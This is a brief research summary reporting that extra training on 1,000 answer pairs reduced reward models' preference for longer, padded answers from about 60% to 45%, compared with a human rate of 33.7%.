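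A small amount of new training can reduce reward models' preference for longer answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models on 1,000 additional pairs in which the worse answer was the padded one. The models then chose the longer answer about 45% of the time, down from 60%, although the 95% interval for the reduction was wide, from 0.7 to 29.7 percentage points. People chose the longer answer even less often, 33.7% of the time.
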